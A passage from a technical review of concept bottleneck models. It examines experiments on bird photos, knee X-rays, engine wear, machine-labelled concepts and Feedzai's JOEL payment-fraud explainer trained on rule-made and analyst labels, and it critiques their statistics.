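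Concepts also helped when the backgrounds in the training images were misleading. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path. They then shuffled the backgrounds in the test images. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of these test birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Several species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute appeared against several backgrounds in training, and the bottleneck models were less likely to associate it with any one of them. Koh and colleagues don't expect this advantage with every list of concepts or every change in the data.

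### Training with fewer cases

On the knee X-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it. That quarter is about 5,300 X-rays, but each needs ten concept labels and a grade, or some 59,000 labels in total. The ordinary network needs only 21,340 grades, one for each training X-ray. Using fewer X-rays with more labels makes sense if another X-ray is expensive and a radiologist can add a few labels to one she is already reading, which is the situation Koh and colleagues have in mind.

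They also derived a formula for a simple case that suggests when concepts save data. Suppose the input has *d* numbers, *k* concepts are noisy linear functions of the input, and the outcome is a noisy linear function of the concepts. The excess error is how far a model's error lies above the lowest possible error. As the number of training cases grows, the excess error of an independent bottleneck divided by that of ordinary regression is at most

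[(*k*/*d*) σ<sub>Y</sub>² + σ<sub>C</sub>²] / (σ<sub>Y</sub>² + σ<sub>C</sub>²)

where σ<sub>C</sub>² is the variance of the noise in the concepts and σ<sub>Y</sub>² that of the noise in the outcome. With ten concepts and 1,000 inputs, the ratio is at most 0.10 if the concepts have a tenth of the outcome's noise variance, and 0.51 if the two are equal. If the concepts have ten times as much, the limit is 0.91 and there may be almost no saving. Vague or badly labelled concepts therefore offer little help with scarce data. The formula also assumes a complete list, because the outcome depends on the input only through the concepts.

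On the bird dataset, there was no such reduction in the training data needed. With few photographs, the joint bottleneck was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. Both were more accurate than the other bottlenecks at every training set size.

### What corrections added

Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the dataset's labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts lowered the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The researchers had used separate X-rays to find which concepts were most worth correcting. Most of the labels came from one radiologist, so the result suggests that a single radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but no radiologist took part in the experiment.

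The independent bottleneck was the most accurate once all ten concepts had their true values, as expected, since its decision layer was trained on true values. A joint model with very little weight on the concepts became slightly worse when given the true values. Corrections also helped less when the decision layer was linear than when it was a small neural network, although the two were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference.

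On the bird dataset, each correction covered a whole group of attributes, such as all the wing colours, and a large gain required correcting several groups. Corrections helped the joint model more when its decision layer received probabilities instead of raw scores, but this change also raised its error without corrections from 19.9% to 22.4%.

Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because the simulated person never makes a mistake and enters labels for the species instead of the photograph. For example, if a young bird has brown wings but adults of its species have black ones, the simulated person enters "black", which helps the model identify the species. A real person looking at the photograph would enter "brown".

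### Hiding concept labels but keeping the cases

Those experiments with less data removed cases together with their concept labels. Companies more often have plenty of cases with known outcomes but few with concept labels. Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso (2022) studied this situation in *Learn to explain yourself, when you can* by hiding concept labels at random in three image collections. The tasks were to tell odd digits from even ones, living things from vehicles, and outdoor clothes from general ones. The concepts were the images' original categories, such as "7", "frog" or "coat". Each image has exactly one category, which fully determines the outcome, so taxonomy coverage is complete and only label coverage varies.

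They compared a standard bottleneck with one that explains only some of its predictions. In the second model, one network predicts both the concepts and the outcome. If the highest concept score is above 0.75, a decision layer instead computes the outcome from the concepts, and the user sees the concepts as the explanation. Otherwise, the model returns the network's direct prediction with no explanation. Unlike the fraud model that passes uncertain payments to an analyst, this model always returns a decision, so its case coverage is the share of cases it explains.

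The table shows the results for living things and vehicles. The F1 score here measures how well the predicted concepts match the true ones, combining precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. For the model that can abstain, the score covers only the images that the model explained.

| Probability that a label is hidden | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck: decision accuracy | 94.6% | 87.6% | 84.3% | 50.4% |
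| Standard bottleneck: F1 of explanations | 0.733 | 0.624 | 0.506 | 0.206 |
| Abstaining model: decision accuracy | 96.4% | 95.9% | 95.6% | 95.5% |
| Abstaining model: F1 of explanations | 0.908 | 0.936 | 0.970 | 0.948 |
| Abstaining model: share of images explained | 65.3% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 0.5% |

With three quarters of the labels hidden, the standard bottleneck did worse than a model that always answers "living", which would be right 60% of the time. The abstaining model lost almost no accuracy, but it was in practice an ordinary network, because it explained only one image in 200. Its accuracy of 95.5% was about the same as the 95.4% of a network that Lockhart and colleagues trained without concepts.

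An F1 score for explanations is hard to interpret without the case coverage, which is the share of images the model explains. When half of the concept labels are hidden, F1 rises from 0.908 to 0.970, but coverage falls from 65% to 11%. The model explains only the images with the highest scores, which tend to be the easy ones. On digits and clothes, F1 reaches 1.0 with three quarters of the labels hidden, but the model explains only 0.1% of the digits and 0.2% of the clothes, or about ten digits and twenty clothes out of 10,000 test images in each collection.

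Scarce labels may not be the main reason the model explained so few digits. A standard bottleneck trained on equally depleted labels still had an F1 of 0.878 over all the digits, so it recognised most of them. The abstaining model probably recognised them too, but with scores below 0.75. This would happen if the hidden labels entered the training data as zeros, which Lockhart and colleagues neither confirm nor rule out. With three quarters of the labels hidden, these false zeros would lower the score of even a clear seven to about 0.25. Leaving the hidden labels out of the loss, or choosing a new threshold for each level of missing labels, might have restored many of the explanations.

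The rule for abstaining also suits only tasks with one concept per case. A payment might score 0.95 for "suspicious payment" and 0.5 for "suspicious delivery". Because the highest score passes the threshold, the model would use and display all its concepts, even though its answer about the delivery is a guess. A fraud model would need a separate threshold for each concept.

An image without a concept label still trains this network to predict the outcome, but it provides no direct information about the concepts. Semi-supervised methods, such as that of Fokkema and colleagues, are designed to learn about the concepts from unlabelled cases too. Their method needs labels only to match variables to concepts. Semi-supervised methods can make better use of a random sample of labels, but they are less reliable when the labelled cases differ systematically from the rest, for example when analysts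 label only payments that a rule has flagged.

### Adding units to an incomplete list

When the concept list is incomplete, developers can add a side path by giving the decision layer extra unnamed units. Forest and colleagues tested this in 2024 on a public dataset of simulated aircraft engines. The models predicted how many flights an engine had left, and the concepts recorded which components had worn beyond a set level. The table gives the root mean square error in flights. Each engine in one group had one worn component out of four possible ones. In the other group, one or both of the engine's two turbines were worn.

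| Model | One of four components | One or both turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 6.79 | 6.41 |
| Parallel outputs | 6.27 | 6.23 |
| Strict bottleneck, yes-or-no concepts | 12.50 | 11.20 |
| Strict bottleneck, graded concepts | 8.08 | 8.13 |
| Named concepts plus unnamed units | 6.65 | 6.46 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 6.15 | 6.37 |

The list included every component that failed in these data, yet the strict bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts had almost twice the error of the ordinary network because the concepts were too coarse. An engine whose fan has just passed the limit has the same concept values as one whose fan is about to fail, so the model must predict the same remaining life for both. A graded score can express how worn the fan is, which explains much of the improvement from 12.50 to 8.08. But the labels record only whether the fan is worn, so the degree of wear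 is extra information that the score was not supposed to carry.

For the first group of engines, the model with unnamed units had 60 of them alongside its four named concepts. These units brought its error slightly below that of the ordinary network but did not make its concept predictions much more accurate. It predicted about 93% of the concepts correctly, about the same as the strict bottleneck with graded scores and below the 96% of the model with parallel outputs.

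When both turbines were worn, the models usually detected only the more worn one. Average concept accuracy in these cases was between 78% and 85%. The CEM and the model with unnamed units predicted the remaining life about as well as the ordinary network, but a mechanic who relied on their explanations would often have repaired only one turbine.

Forest and colleagues also state that these two designs can accurately predict an engine's remaining life with a very incomplete concept list. That is plausible, but the additional values restore only the accuracy of the prediction. If only the fan is worn and "fan" is not on the list, the model may correctly predict ten more flights and mark every listed component as healthy.

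The proposed way of correcting these models has the same limitation. A mechanic inspects a component when its concept score exceeds 0.5, and if she finds wear, she sets the concept to 1 for all later flights. In an example with a worn turbine, this brought the predicted life closer to the true value. But an unlisted component has no score to prompt an inspection, and a listed component that the model wrongly judges healthy scores too low to prompt one.

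### Concepts found without a list

Another option is to extract concepts from a trained network instead of using the experts' list. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) recorded a network's internal values for many images in a table **A**, with one row per image. They approximated **A** as a product, **A** ≈ **UC**ᵀ, where **U** and **C** have no negative entries. They treat each column of **C**, which is a direction in the network's internal values, as a concept. Each row of **U** shows how strongly these concepts are present in one image.

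For a new image, the model measures how well the internal values match each direction and discards weak matches. A linear decision layer then uses the rest. Its accuracy was close to that of the original network:

- 79.0% against 80.9% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday objects
- 74.6% against 76.7% on the bird photographs
- 50.9% against 53.7% on photographs of places

On the bird dataset, an earlier method that looked for 112 human-labelled attributes inside an existing network was only 58.8% accurate. The discovered concepts recovered most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the human-labelled attributes missed much of what the network uses.

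The discovered concepts have numbers instead of names, however. When Schrodi and colleagues removed the saw blade from a picture of a chainsaw, the match with concept 1985 dropped sharply. A person can reasonably name that concept "saw blade", but thousands of concepts need names, and some may not correspond to any term that experts use. The explanations can also be long. The model used an average of 21 concepts per image on ImageNet but 81 on the bird dataset.

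This method therefore restores accuracy and may describe more fully what the network responds to, but it doesn't explain decisions in the experts' terms. It may be more useful for finding concepts missing from a taxonomy. Fraud analysts could look at the payments that most strongly match a discovered direction and decide whether those payments share a property worth naming.

### Labels written by machine

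Software can also supply concept names and labels. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) built bottlenecks without human concept labels. They asked the language model GPT-3 to list important features of each category, things often seen around it, and broader categories that include it. They then removed long phrases, near-duplicates, concepts too similar to a category name, and concepts that CLIP hardly detected in the training images.

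CLIP then scored every training image for every remaining concept. The researchers trained one unit per concept so that its scores across the images resembled CLIP's, giving extra weight to images with strong scores. They deleted units that did not match CLIP well enough. Finally, they trained a linear decision layer with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per category.

Across five image datasets, these models were 2 to 5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks. Their accuracy was 72.0% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for ordinary networks. On the bird images it was 74.3%, compared with 76.7%, although the researchers used neither the human labels nor the human list of attributes.

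Oikarinen and colleagues also traced some errors to particular concepts. Their ImageNet model mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet because it had detected "a hat", and setting that concept to zero produced the right answer. They also edited ten weights in the decision layer by hand, which corrected 38 predictions on other images and made 17 others wrong. Other errors came from the limits of the concept list. For example, telling two species of snake apart may require fine patterns that are hard to put into words.

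However, the test for keeping a concept compares the unit with CLIP, so a concept that CLIP consistently misidentifies can pass. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that the method may do worse where CLIP lacks specialist knowledge, as with medical images. For such fields, they recommend methods that use expert labels where these exist. They also suggest that experts help with the concept list, because automatic lists may omit important concepts.

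Skirzyński and colleagues later compared machine and human concept labels on datasets of skin images and bird images. On each dataset, they trained one bottleneck model on human labels and another with the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, then replaced the predicted concepts with their true values.

| Data and source of labels | No corrections | Up to one concept corrected | All concepts corrected |
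|---|---|---|---|
| Skin images, clinicians | 69.0% | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| Skin images, machine | 69.7% | 62.4% | 68.8% |
| Birds, people | 39.6% | 43.6% | 70.6% |
| Birds, machine | 84.8% | 83.6% | 44.5% |

The two models for skin images were almost equally accurate before any corrections, so a developer who compared only their accuracy would have chosen the cheaper labels. But correcting one concept lowered the machine-labelled model's accuracy by 7 points, and its accuracy never rose above the starting level. On average, a clinician who examined the image carefully and corrected this model would have received worse advice than without the corrections.

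On the robots with known concepts, machine-labelled models also lost accuracy when their own answers were rounded to yes or no, which suggests leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues do not report that test for the skin images and birds, so leakage is a likely cause there but not the only possible one. CLIP's labels for a term may also differ from what clinicians mean by it. The decision layer would then have learned how CLIP's labels for "streaks" relate to melanoma, and clinicians' labels would be the wrong input.

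The bird figures are less certain because they come from a single training run on 25 of the 200 species, with about 1,400 photographs. The model with human labels was far less accurate than the bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues, which got 76% to 80% right on all 200 species. Skirzyński and colleagues used each crowdworker's original labels instead of a majority vote within the species, which they say limited the model's accuracy. The smaller training set probably contributed too. Human labels are therefore not always good, and concept models may have succeeded on birds partly because of how researchers cleaned the labels.

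## A payment-fraud system with an expert taxonomy, labels from rules and analysts' corrections

Balayan and colleagues built JOEL for a fraud prevention system that was already checking payments for an online retailer. The system stored no concept labels, so they used its existing rules to label 9.3 million payments. Three fraud analysts then labelled 1,561 payments by hand. JOEL predicted the rule-made labels well, but on the payments the analysts had labelled, its concept scores were on average hardly better than guesses. Training on some of the analysts' labels improved its predictions for most concepts and worsened them for others.

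### What the analysts look for

The researchers worked with Feedzai, a company that uses machine learning to prevent financial crime. According to Balayan's master's thesis, *Human-Interpretable Explanations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2020), Feedzai's analysts review flagged payments in a case management application and have no training in machine learning.

Balayan and colleagues worked with experienced analysts to draw up a taxonomy of short keywords for the patterns analysts check during a review. A broad concept such as "suspicious billing shipping" groups several narrower patterns and shows the analyst which part of the order to inspect. She then checks for herself whether the name is malformed or the two addresses do not match.

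JOEL's results cover twelve of these broad concepts. A broad concept gives the model more positive examples to learn from. Suppose malformed names appear in 0.1% of payments and mismatched addresses in 0.4%. A broad concept that covers both is present in up to 0.5% of payments, whereas a model that predicts them separately has to learn malformed names from only 0.1%. But the broad concept makes the explanation vaguer. The model may also learn to recognise only mismatched addresses, and the results for the broad concept would barely show that it misses malformed names.

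Three of the twelve concepts describe legitimate behaviour: "all details match", "nothing suspicious" and "good customer history". Analysts need reasons for accepting a payment as well as for rejecting it. If the list contained only fraud patterns, the explanation for an accepted payment would be empty, and the analyst couldn't tell whether the model had found evidence in the customer's favour or had found nothing. JOEL scores each concept separately, so it could report contradictory concepts, such as "nothing suspicious" and "suspicious email", for the same payment.

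### Labels from rules

Each of the retailer's rules has a readable description, which often suggests a concept. Balayan and colleagues made 300 links between rules and concepts, and fraud specialists checked them. Software then labeled each of the 9.3 million payments with every concept linked to a rule the payment had triggered.

One payment in their example triggered two rules:

| Triggered rule | Linked concepts |
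|---|---|
| The order contains risky product styles | Suspicious items |
| The user tried *n* different cards last week | Suspicious customer, suspicious payment |

This payment therefore has three concepts, so its row of labels contains three ones and nine zeros. The ones come from rules that a specialist has checked, but the zeros mean only that no linked rule fired.

Linking rules to concepts also involves judgement. In a patent for the method, Belém and colleagues link the card rule only to "suspicious customer" in one place, and to both "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment" in another. Under the first version, the payment in the example would have two concepts instead of three.

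If a concept has no rule, no payment gets labeled as having it, so the model has no positive examples and can't learn the concept. Balayan and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. None of the twelve concepts is in quite this position, because the researchers report an AUC for each one, and calculating an AUC requires at least one payment with the concept.

The legitimate concepts come close, however, because the retailer's rules target unusual payments and few describe normal ones. An everyday order from a regular customer probably triggers no rule, so it gets twelve zeros, including one for "nothing suspicious".

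A developer could instead mark "nothing suspicious" as present whenever no fraud rule fires. This would produce millions of positive examples, but it would also attach that label to every fraud the rules miss, and the model would learn to show analysts "nothing suspicious" for such payments.

Labelling by rules requires linking the rules to concepts, which Balayan and colleagues consider negligible work compared with labelling a large dataset by hand. The analysts labelled only 1,561 payments, about one in 6,000 of the total.

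### Choosing a model by its fraud recall

The researchers divided the payments by date. They trained the models on the earliest 47% and used the next 16% to decide when to stop training and where to set the thresholds. They chose between models on the following 9%, the test set, and checked the chosen model on the last 28%, the production set. A two-month gap separates the test and production sets because a payment firm also has to wait between choosing a model and using it. The share of fraudulent payments fell from 2.5% in the training data to 1.5% in the two later sets.

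For comparison, the researchers trained a network that predicts the concepts and the decision in parallel. They trained 71 versions each of JOEL and the parallel network, varying details such as the number and size of the layers. Fourteen of the fifteen versions with the highest fraud recall were JOEL. The best JOEL version caught 22.81% of the fraud at a false positive rate of 3%. The best parallel version ranked twelfth and caught 19.95%. Flagging payments at random would catch 3% at the same false positive rate.

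The test set contained about 12,600 frauds, so a gap of nearly three percentage points is too large to be due to chance in which payments were included. But both figures are slightly inflated, because each is the highest of 71 results on the same payments. The chosen model's recall on the production set would be a fairer figure, but Balayan and colleagues report only its concept results there.

Koh and colleagues had found the opposite on bird photographs, where parallel outputs made the fewest errors. Balayan and colleagues do not explain why the bottleneck did better on fraud. They also did not compare JOEL with an ordinary network without concepts or with the retailer's existing model, so their results do not show whether using concepts made fraud detection less accurate.

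The researchers chose the model with the highest recall and used its agreement with the rule-made labels only to break ties. This is understandable for a business that has to limit how many honest customers it turns away. But some of the parallel models predicted the concepts better, and choosing this way favours a bottleneck whose concept scores leak information about fraud. The researchers could instead have chosen the model with the highest recall among those that reached a minimum AUC for the concepts.

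Dropout, a common training technique, may also have encouraged leakage. At each training step, it switched off a random 20% of the units in the concept layer, which keeps the decision layer from depending too much on any one unit. In a bottleneck, however, dropout may reward concept scores that each carry some general information about fraud, because one score can then replace another.

The width of the bottleneck is also unclear. According to Balayan and colleagues, the chosen model has five hidden layers, a concept layer with 32 units and a decision layer with 14, but there are only twelve concepts and two possible decisions. If the decision layer used all 32 units, twenty of them would be unnamed and would let information reach the decision without passing through a named concept. Twelve and two make 14, so the published sizes may instead describe the outputs in some way the text does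 not explain.

### Agreement with the rules

The table shows the AUC of JOEL's scores for each concept. The first column of figures is based on the rule-made labels in the production set. The other two are based on the analysts' labels for 561 payments, before and after JOEL trained on the other payments they had labelled.

| Concept | Rule-made labels | Analysts' labels, before | Analysts' labels, after |
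|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious items | 0.8499 | 0.2911 | 0.7119 |
| Suspicious IP | 0.9190 | 0.4760 | 0.7215 |
| Suspicious billing shipping | 0.8921 | 0.5943 | 0.7531 |
| Suspicious delivery | 0.6467 | 0.5962 | 0.6368 |
| Suspicious email | 0.9376 | 0.6231 | 0.7222 |
| Suspicious payment | 0.9156 | 0.6971 | 0.7170 |
| Suspicious device | 0.8862 | 0.7348 | 0.7799 |
| High speed ordering | 0.9468 | 0.7365 | 0.6874 |
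| Suspicious customer | 0.9401 | 0.4621 | 0.3640 |
| All details match | 0.6470 | 0.3496 | 0.3976 |
| Nothing suspicious | 0.7169 | 0.4151 | 0.3425 |
| Good customer history | 0.8370 | 0.4250 | 0.3266 |
| Average of the twelve rows | 0.8446 | 0.5334 | 0.5967 |

With rule-made labels, the mean AUC was 0.8446, and nine of the twelve concepts scored above 0.8. The two weakest were "suspicious delivery" at 0.6467 and "all details match" at 0.6470. Balayan and colleagues suspect poor label coverage in both cases. "Suspicious delivery" has only five rules, which are rarely triggered, whereas an even split of the 300 links would give each concept 25. "All details match" probably has poor coverage because few rules describe legitimate behaviour.

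The researchers did not vary the number of labels, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of coverage from other causes. They also do not report how many rules point to the other concepts or how many payments have each concept. "Suspicious delivery" might also be difficult because the payment data contain little information about the address, or because its five rules test for unrelated things.

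A concept with few rules can still be easy to learn. One with a single rule that triggers often could be the easiest of all, because the model would only have to learn that rule. The researchers could test their explanation by deleting most of the positive labels for "suspicious email", which had an AUC of 0.9376, and retraining the model. If the AUC fell to about 0.65, that would show that a shortage of positive labels is enough to produce the result for "suspicious delivery".

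Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the production set contains about 2.6 million payments. Even if only 0.1% of them had the delivery concept, the standard error of its AUC would be below 0.01.

*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) also attributes a concept error to a shortage of examples, in a model that judges from photographs whether a sheep is in pain. One of the model's concepts is nose shape. In twelve test images, it labelled six noses "extended-V" that annotators had labelled "shallow-U". It judged all six sheep to be free of pain, and the wrong label counted towards that verdict. Severely affected sheep are rare, so the model had few examples of some nose shapes. Twelve images are only an illustration, but they show how a model can attach the name of a poorly learned concept to a different visual cue that happens to help with the decision.

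Even the high AUCs in the first column are weaker evidence than they seem, because the 0.9468 for "high speed ordering", for example, shows only that JOEL can predict which payments triggered a linked rule. If a rule limits the number of orders per hour and the features include that number, the network can reproduce the rule. An analyst who wants to know which rules were triggered could read their descriptions instead, and a description such as "tried five cards last week" is more informative than the concept "suspicious customer".

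The concept scores would be more useful if they also identified suspicious payments that no rule catches, but labels made from rules can't be used to test this. If JOEL gives a high delivery score to a payment that no delivery rule covers, the label is 0 and the score counts against the model, even if every analyst would agree with it.

Balayan and colleagues conclude that JOEL can generalise its explanations, which is true in the sense that it predicts the labels the rules will give to later payments. The hand-labelled payments can help to show whether it also learned what the analysts mean by the concepts.

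### Agreement with the analysts

The three analysts reviewed payments much as they would at work. After each review, they answered a prompt about which patterns they had noticed by selecting concepts from the taxonomy, and they recorded their decision. Balayan and colleagues set aside the last 561 of the 1,561 payments for testing.

On these payments, the AUC for "suspicious items" was 0.2911, down from 0.8499 with rule-made labels. Because the AUC was below 0.5, JOEL tended to give lower scores to the payments that the analysts had marked. Six of the twelve concepts had AUCs below 0.5. The average AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.58 for the nine fraud concepts and from 0.73 to 0.40 for the three legitimate concepts.

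"High speed ordering" and "suspicious device" had the highest scores, at about 0.74. The rules for these concepts may use much the same facts as the analysts do. For example, the time between two orders is the same for both, whereas whether a product is suspicious depends on what the shop normally sells.

The comparison changes both the labels and the payments. The researchers could have separated the two effects by also comparing JOEL's scores with the rule-made labels on the 561 payments. If the AUC for "suspicious items" stayed near 0.85, the rules and the analysts would disagree about the concept. If it fell there too, the 561 payments would be harder or different.

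Comparing the rules' labels directly with the analysts' labels would be simpler still and would not involve the model. Balayan and colleagues report neither check. The patent by Belém and colleagues describes this comparison as an optional step, in which the developer discards rule-made labels that match human labels poorly.

Random mistakes in the labels cannot explain an AUC as low as 0.29, because they pull it towards 0.5. Something must have made the scores and the analysts' labels run in opposite directions, and the way payments reach analysts could do this. Suppose a rule flags expensive trainers, but analysts become suspicious when an order contains ten identical coats. A payment can come up for review for either reason, and few orders combine the two, so most reviewed orders with trainers will lack the coats. A model that has learned the rule will then give its lowest scores to the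 orders that the analysts mark, even if trainers and coats are unrelated among payments as a whole.

The analysts may also use a concept's name differently from the specialists who checked the links. An analyst who sees that a customer tried five cards might select only "suspicious payment", but the rule also assigns "suspicious customer". With the analysts' labels, "suspicious payment" still had an AUC of 0.70, while "suspicious customer" dropped from 0.94 to 0.46. This pattern fits the explanation but could have other causes.

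### Training on the analysts' labels

Balayan and colleagues designed JOEL to keep learning while analysts use it, a process they call human teaching. The analyst sees the fraud score and the predicted concepts, reviews the payment and marks the patterns she based her decision on. After a set number of reviews, JOEL uses this feedback to adjust the network's weights, which changes how it treats later payments. Balayan and colleagues did not test concept correction, which would change the decision on the payment under review.

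Their experiment used the stored labels instead of live feedback. They trained JOEL on 800 analyst-labelled payments, used another 200 to choose the settings, and then trained the best version on all 1,000. They raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, from 0.0001 to 0.05 so that these few payments could change a network trained on more than four million.

Afterwards, AUC on the 561 test payments was higher for eight concepts and lower for four. "Suspicious items" improved most, from 0.29 to 0.71. "Suspicious delivery" gained only 0.04 and was now the weakest of the fraud concepts above chance. "Suspicious customer" and all three concepts that describe legitimate payments stayed below chance.

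Balayan and colleagues report that the mean AUC rose from 0.5393 to 0.6125, the 13.57% improvement given in their abstract. But the twelve rows in their table average about 0.533 and 0.597, an improvement of 11.9%. The reported means may include an output that the table omits, such as the fraud decision, or they may be a mistake. For the rule-made labels, the reported mean matches the printed rows.

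The more important problem is that one concept, "suspicious items", accounts for over half of the improvement. The average AUC of the other eleven rises only from 0.555 to 0.586. Much of the gain on "suspicious items" may also have been easy to achieve. Before the training, JOEL ranked payments largely backwards on this concept, so reversing its scores would have given an AUC of 0.7089. Training on 1,000 payments brought it to 0.7119.

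Reversing the scores would also raise the AUC of the four concepts that stayed below chance. For "good customer history", it would rise from 0.33 to 0.67. A developer shouldn't use the test payments to choose which scores to reverse, but could have found the problem in the 200 payments used for choosing settings. Until someone has found the cause, it would be safer to hide these concepts, because analysts are currently less likely to agree that a payment shows "good customer history" when its score for that concept is high.

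Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. The researchers do not report how many of the 561 payments had each concept. If a concept were present in only 2% of them, a change of less than about 0.11 would probably not be statistically significant. Only "suspicious items", "suspicious IP" and "suspicious billing shipping" changed by more than that. For a common concept, though, even a decline of 0.10 would be hard to attribute to chance.

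The large training steps may have caused some of the losses by erasing what the network had learned from the rules. Belém and colleagues later warned that such steps can also make a model unlearn the decision task. Balayan and colleagues mention gains in predictive accuracy in their conclusion but report no fraud recall for JOEL after this training. The retailer would need that figure before using the retrained model, because it might explain its decisions better but miss more fraud.

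### How reliable the analysts' labels are

Balayan and colleagues measured how often each analyst judged payments correctly without an explanation before adding her to the pool of teachers. The three analysts were right 63.6%, 61.2% and 59.7% of the time, all above the 50% minimum.

These figures are hard to interpret without the share of fraud among the payments, which the researchers do not give. In the feature attribution experiment of *How can I choose an explainer?*, half of the payments were fraudulent. With that share, someone guessing would be right half of the time, so 60% would be only a little better. If 2% of the payments were fraudulent, someone who accepted every payment would be right 98% of the time. The payments may also have been unusually difficult to judge, because the fraud system decides the clear cases itself and sends analysts the rest.

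The figures also measure the analysts' decisions rather than their concept labels. An analyst can correctly see that the billing and delivery addresses differ and still wrongly reject a customer who is sending a present. Accuracy on fraud is therefore weak evidence of who gives the best concept labels.

In their patent, Belém and colleagues suggest giving more weight to feedback from more accurate experts and sending each concept to the experts who know it best. Both ideas are sensible but require good measurements. If each analyst had judged 100 payments, the standard error would be about five percentage points, and the difference between 59.7% and 63.6% would be too small to rank the analysts.

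In the planned feedback process, an analyst marks the patterns she based her decision on, so a concept she leaves unmarked may still be present. If a stolen card is enough to reject a payment, she may never check the email address, and "suspicious email" gets a zero anyway. The analysts' labels can therefore contain false zeros, as the rule-made ones do. Asking for "present", "absent" or "not checked" would avoid this but slow the review. Analysts who see JOEL's concepts first may also tend to agree with them, in which case the model would partly learn from its own predictions.

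Balayan and colleagues suggest that the four concepts that got worse did so because the analysts understood them differently. They don't report how often the analysts agreed. The usual measure for this is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Suppose two analysts each find a suspicious delivery in 10 of 100 payments, and 5 of these are the same payments. They agree on 90 payments, but would be expected to agree on 82 by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, even though they agree on 90% of the payments.

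*Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud* (2026) reports kappa for a different fraud task. Two people with training in digital forensics labelled 228 reports from fraud victims with the forms of manipulation the fraudster had used. Their average kappa was 0.68. Kappa was lowest for "liking" (0.48) and "reciprocity" (0.49), which each had fewer than 30 positive cases. Kappa is unstable with so few cases, so a low value may not mean that the concept is unclear. JOEL's rarer concepts would probably have the same problem.

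To deal with disagreement, Balayan and colleagues propose using only feedback on which several analysts agree. This would remove some bad labels, but each payment would need several reviews. If three analysts had to review every payment, the same 1,561 reviews would cover only about 520 payments, and rare concepts would have even fewer examples. The payments they agreed on would also be the clearer ones, so a model tested on them would appear to agree with analysts more often than it does in daily use, when it also handles payments that analysts dispute.

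Nobody outside the project can settle these questions, because the payments and the rules are private. Keeping them private is reasonable, since payment records contain personal data and published rules would help fraudsters evade them. But the researchers could still publish how many payments had each concept according to the rules and according to the analysts, and how often the two agreed. These figures would not reveal any customer or rule, and they would show whether "suspicious items" failed because the rules mislabelled it or because JOEL did not learn it.

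## Payment fraud with few expert labels, and explaining an existing model

After JOEL, the researchers at Feedzai looked for better ways to combine the many concept labels that rules produce with the few that analysts provide. They then found that a fraud model built around concepts caught less fraud than an ordinary one. From 2022, they left the fraud model unchanged and trained a second model to explain its scores.

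### Combining rule labels with expert labels

Belém and colleagues used about six million online payments and a taxonomy of 14 concepts. Every payment had a fraud label, as well as concept labels that software derived from the rules the payment triggered. Experts labelled only about 1,300 of the payments. Fraud was overrepresented in this group, at 37%, compared with 2% of payments in the training period and 4% in the test period.

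The researchers trained networks in which the concepts feed the decision. They compared three ways of training them:

- on 842 expert-labelled payments alone
- in two stages, with pre-training on 4.8 million rule-labelled payments and then fine-tuning on expert labels
- from scratch on mixed batches, where a batch is the small group of payments that a network processes before each change to its weights, and one payment in ten had expert labels

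The table gives fraud recall at a 5% false positive rate and the concepts' mean average precision, measured against the experts' labels.

| Training | Fraud recall | Concept precision |
|---|---|---|
| 842 expert-labelled payments | about 15% at best | above 50% for only six models |
| Pre-training on rule labels | above 50% for most models | mostly 20–30% |
| Pre-training, then fine-tuning on mixed batches | 45–80% | 28–40% in one group of models, 45–60% in another |
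| Mixed batches from scratch | above 54% for most models | better than pre-training alone, worse than fine-tuning |

Pre-training at least tripled the baseline's recall, but the concept predictions got much worse. In a later sample from the same company, the average concept was present in 18% of payments. If the 14 concepts were about as common here, a precision of 20–30% is not much better than random guessing.

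Belém and colleagues suspect that noise in the rule labels caused the drop. They compared the rules' labels with the experts' using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of concepts that both sources assign by the number that at least one assigns. For example, if the rules assign "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment" and an expert assigns "suspicious payment" and "suspicious delivery", the index is 1/3. They report a low index but don't give its value. JOEL's results didn't show whether the rules and the analysts disagreed or the model had failed on harder payments. The low index shows that disagreement was at least part of the problem in this closely related dataset.

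Fine-tuning on expert labels then recovered most of the lost precision. Concept predictions improved as the share of expert labels in the batches grew. Recall stayed about the same, with only a few models catching more fraud than before. Fine-tuning on expert labels alone produced the model with the best balance between the two tasks.

Belém and colleagues recommend freezing the hidden layers during fine-tuning, so that only the concept and decision layers change and the network doesn't unlearn fraud detection. This limits what the experts can teach the model, because the frozen layers still compute values that helped predict rules and fraud. If none of those values reflects what makes a delivery suspicious to an expert, the concept layer can't learn it from 842 labels.

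A different weakness of training from scratch on mixed batches is that the network may memorise the expert-labelled payments instead of learning the concepts. If a tenth of every batch comes from the same 842 payments, a single pass through the 4.8 million others repeats each of the 842 more than 600 times. Memorisation could explain why this method did worse than fine-tuning on both tasks.

### What the gains of 417.8% and 9.26% mean

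Belém and colleagues report improvements of 417.8% in fraud recall and 9.26% in concept precision, both relative to the model trained on 842 payments. A 417.8% increase takes recall from about 15% to about 78%, a gain of 63 percentage points. They don't report the baseline's concept precision, but if it was 55%, a 9.26% increase would bring it to about 60%.

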